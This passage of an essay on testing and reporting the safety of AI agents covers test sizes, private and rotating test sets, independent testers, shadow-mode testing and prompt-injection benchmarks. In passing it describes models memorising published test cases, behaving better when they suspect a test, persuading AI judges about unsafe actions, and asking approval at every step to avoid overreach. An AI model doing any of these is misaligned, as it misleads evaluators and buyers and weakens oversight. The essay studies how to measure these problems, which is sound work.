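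The number of runs is missing, and knowing it could change a buyer's decision. With the confirmation policy on, the older GPT-5.6 Terra had unintended outcomes in 5.7% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Astra. If OpenAI ran each model 100 times, Astra's true rate could be from 1.0% to 8.5%, and the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Chance would almost certainly not explain the difference if each model had 1,000 independent runs.

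OpenAI could probably fill most of these gaps without running anything new. It must know how many runs it made, and its records should include how long they took, how many tokens they used, and whether the agent finished the job.

### Training to the test

If buyers start paying for a good score, developers will train their models to get one, which can be good for buyers. A developer that teaches its model never to split a payment to evade a limit, in any wording and with any tool, will deserve its better score. The training becomes a problem when a model learns only the test's particular cases and behaves as before everywhere else.

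Testing a model on new cases can show whether it has learned the published ones. Suppose a model fails 1% of 1,000 published cases and 4% of 1,000 new ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but the new cases might be harder, so the tester should run other models on both sets. If the other models fail about as often on both, the first model has probably learned the published cases, and the buyer should rely on the 4% figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed this pattern on CAISI's public and private software-engineering tests.

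Private test sets therefore help, but they don't stay private for long. To test a closed model, an outsider usually has to send the cases to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but the tester would struggle to prove a breach. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping test sets hidden and replacing them regularly, which limits what a developer gains from any one leak.

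Replacing the test set makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. To make the scores comparable, the tester can run a few reference models on both the old and new sets each time the set changes. GPT-5.6 Sol served this purpose by accident, since it appeared in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions of the Gray Swan test. Several reference models would be better than one, because any single model may be unusually vulnerable or resistant to a new attack.

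Developers can also improve a score without changing the cases. A model that asks for approval at every step will rarely overreach, so the report needs a field for permitted work. If an AI judge scores the model, the model may learn to write persuasive explanations for unsafe actions. Qi and colleagues would have ordinary software check firm rules and use AI judges only for matters of degree. A program that adds up the refunds on an order gives the same total however the model explains them.

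### Who runs the tests

A developer that chooses its own test can pick the one that makes its model look best. Independent testers remove that choice, and they seem to document their work somewhat better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, mostly on capability. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with entries from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them.

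Neither figure is impressive, and none of the results from agents included an evaluation plan or a statement of limits. This complete absence may be partly due to the database's automatic converters, which could miss details that the original publications include.

Outside checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Of the 181 measurements reported by more than one organization, 94 differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these differences, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, but a buyer still has good reason to want a second result before signing a large contract.

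Independence depends on who pays for the test and who owns it, as the conflicts at AIUC and Gray Swan show. Vendors could pay into a common fund, and a body such as MLCommons could assign the testers.

### Models that recognize tests and attacks that age

A reporting form cannot stop a model from behaving better when it suspects a test, but testers can make the test harder to recognize. Qi and colleagues recommend "shadow mode", in which an agent receives real requests but software blocks its actions. At the refund desk, the agent would read incoming messages and attempt refunds while an employee made the actual payments.

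Shadow mode works best for short tasks. After the software blocks a refund, the order still shows no refund, and an agent that checks it may detect that something is wrong or try again. The tester can have the tools return a fake confirmation, but keeping the fake results consistent over 40 steps requires a convincing copy of the shop's systems.

Records from real use avoid the problem, since there is no test for the agent to recognize. NIST says its researchers are developing tools that check an agent's work as it goes and leave a machine-readable audit trail. A vendor could add figures from such records to its report after six months of sales, but they would come too late for the first customers and would miss any overreach that the checks failed to catch.

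Old attacks are easier to resist. The attacks in InjecAgent, a fixed set of hijacking tests from 2024, succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4 in 24% to 47% of cases. By 2026, the standard version had success rates near zero against most of the models Li and colleagues tested, so they switched to a harder version. A vendor can still quote a perfect score on such a test. If the report dates the attacks, a buyer can see that they are two years old and ask for an adaptive test.

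### What disclosure gives attackers

A detailed report could help an attacker find an agent's weak points. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that people once raised the same objection to open-source software, and that openness let people find and fix flaws faster. They would publish a system's design, test methods and general hazards, and share working attacks only through trusted channels. Qi and colleagues make nearly the same division, publishing totals and cleaned-up records but withholding the text of attacks.

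A programmer can often fix a software flaw within days and send every customer the patch, but a model may remain vulnerable to hijacking until its developer trains a new one. The same attack may also work on other developers' models. Vendors therefore have reason to keep successful attacks secret for longer than is usual in software.

Reports should still include failure rates. A thief can easily try an attack on the shop's agent, but the shop can't safely try it on ten vendors' products before buying one. With a failure rate for each type of harm, the shop can decide which safeguards it needs. If the report leaves out the attack text, a thief learns little more from the rates than that some agents are easier targets than others.

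### The cost for small developers

Chae and colleagues take seriously the worry that compulsory disclosure burdens small firms and rarely informs its intended readers, as critics say of nutrition labels and privacy notices. They answer that the readers of model cards are technically skilled. Engineers choosing an open-weight model often are, but the head of a customer-service department choosing a finished product is much less likely to be. Their answer also doesn't address the burden on small firms.

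Automation helps with the paperwork. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would fill in the card from records that the build process already creates, and Reuel and colleagues draw on existing databases to spare testers another form. Someone still has to run the tests. At $1.50 a run, close to what Claude Opus 4.8 cost per task on AutomationBench-AA, 3,000 runs would cost $4,500. That is a negligible amount for OpenAI, but a small company that repeated the test every month, as its supplier updated the model, would pay $54,000 a year, not including the cost of writing new attacks.

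The requirement could depend on what an agent can do. A product that only looks up orders can't overpay anyone, so its vendor could skip the overreach test. The vendor of a product that moves money could run the full test once a year and a shorter one after each update. Running 300 trials would cost $450, and if none failed, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%. Small vendors could also share a test for a common job such as refunds, so that they wouldn't each have to write their own and shops could compare the results.
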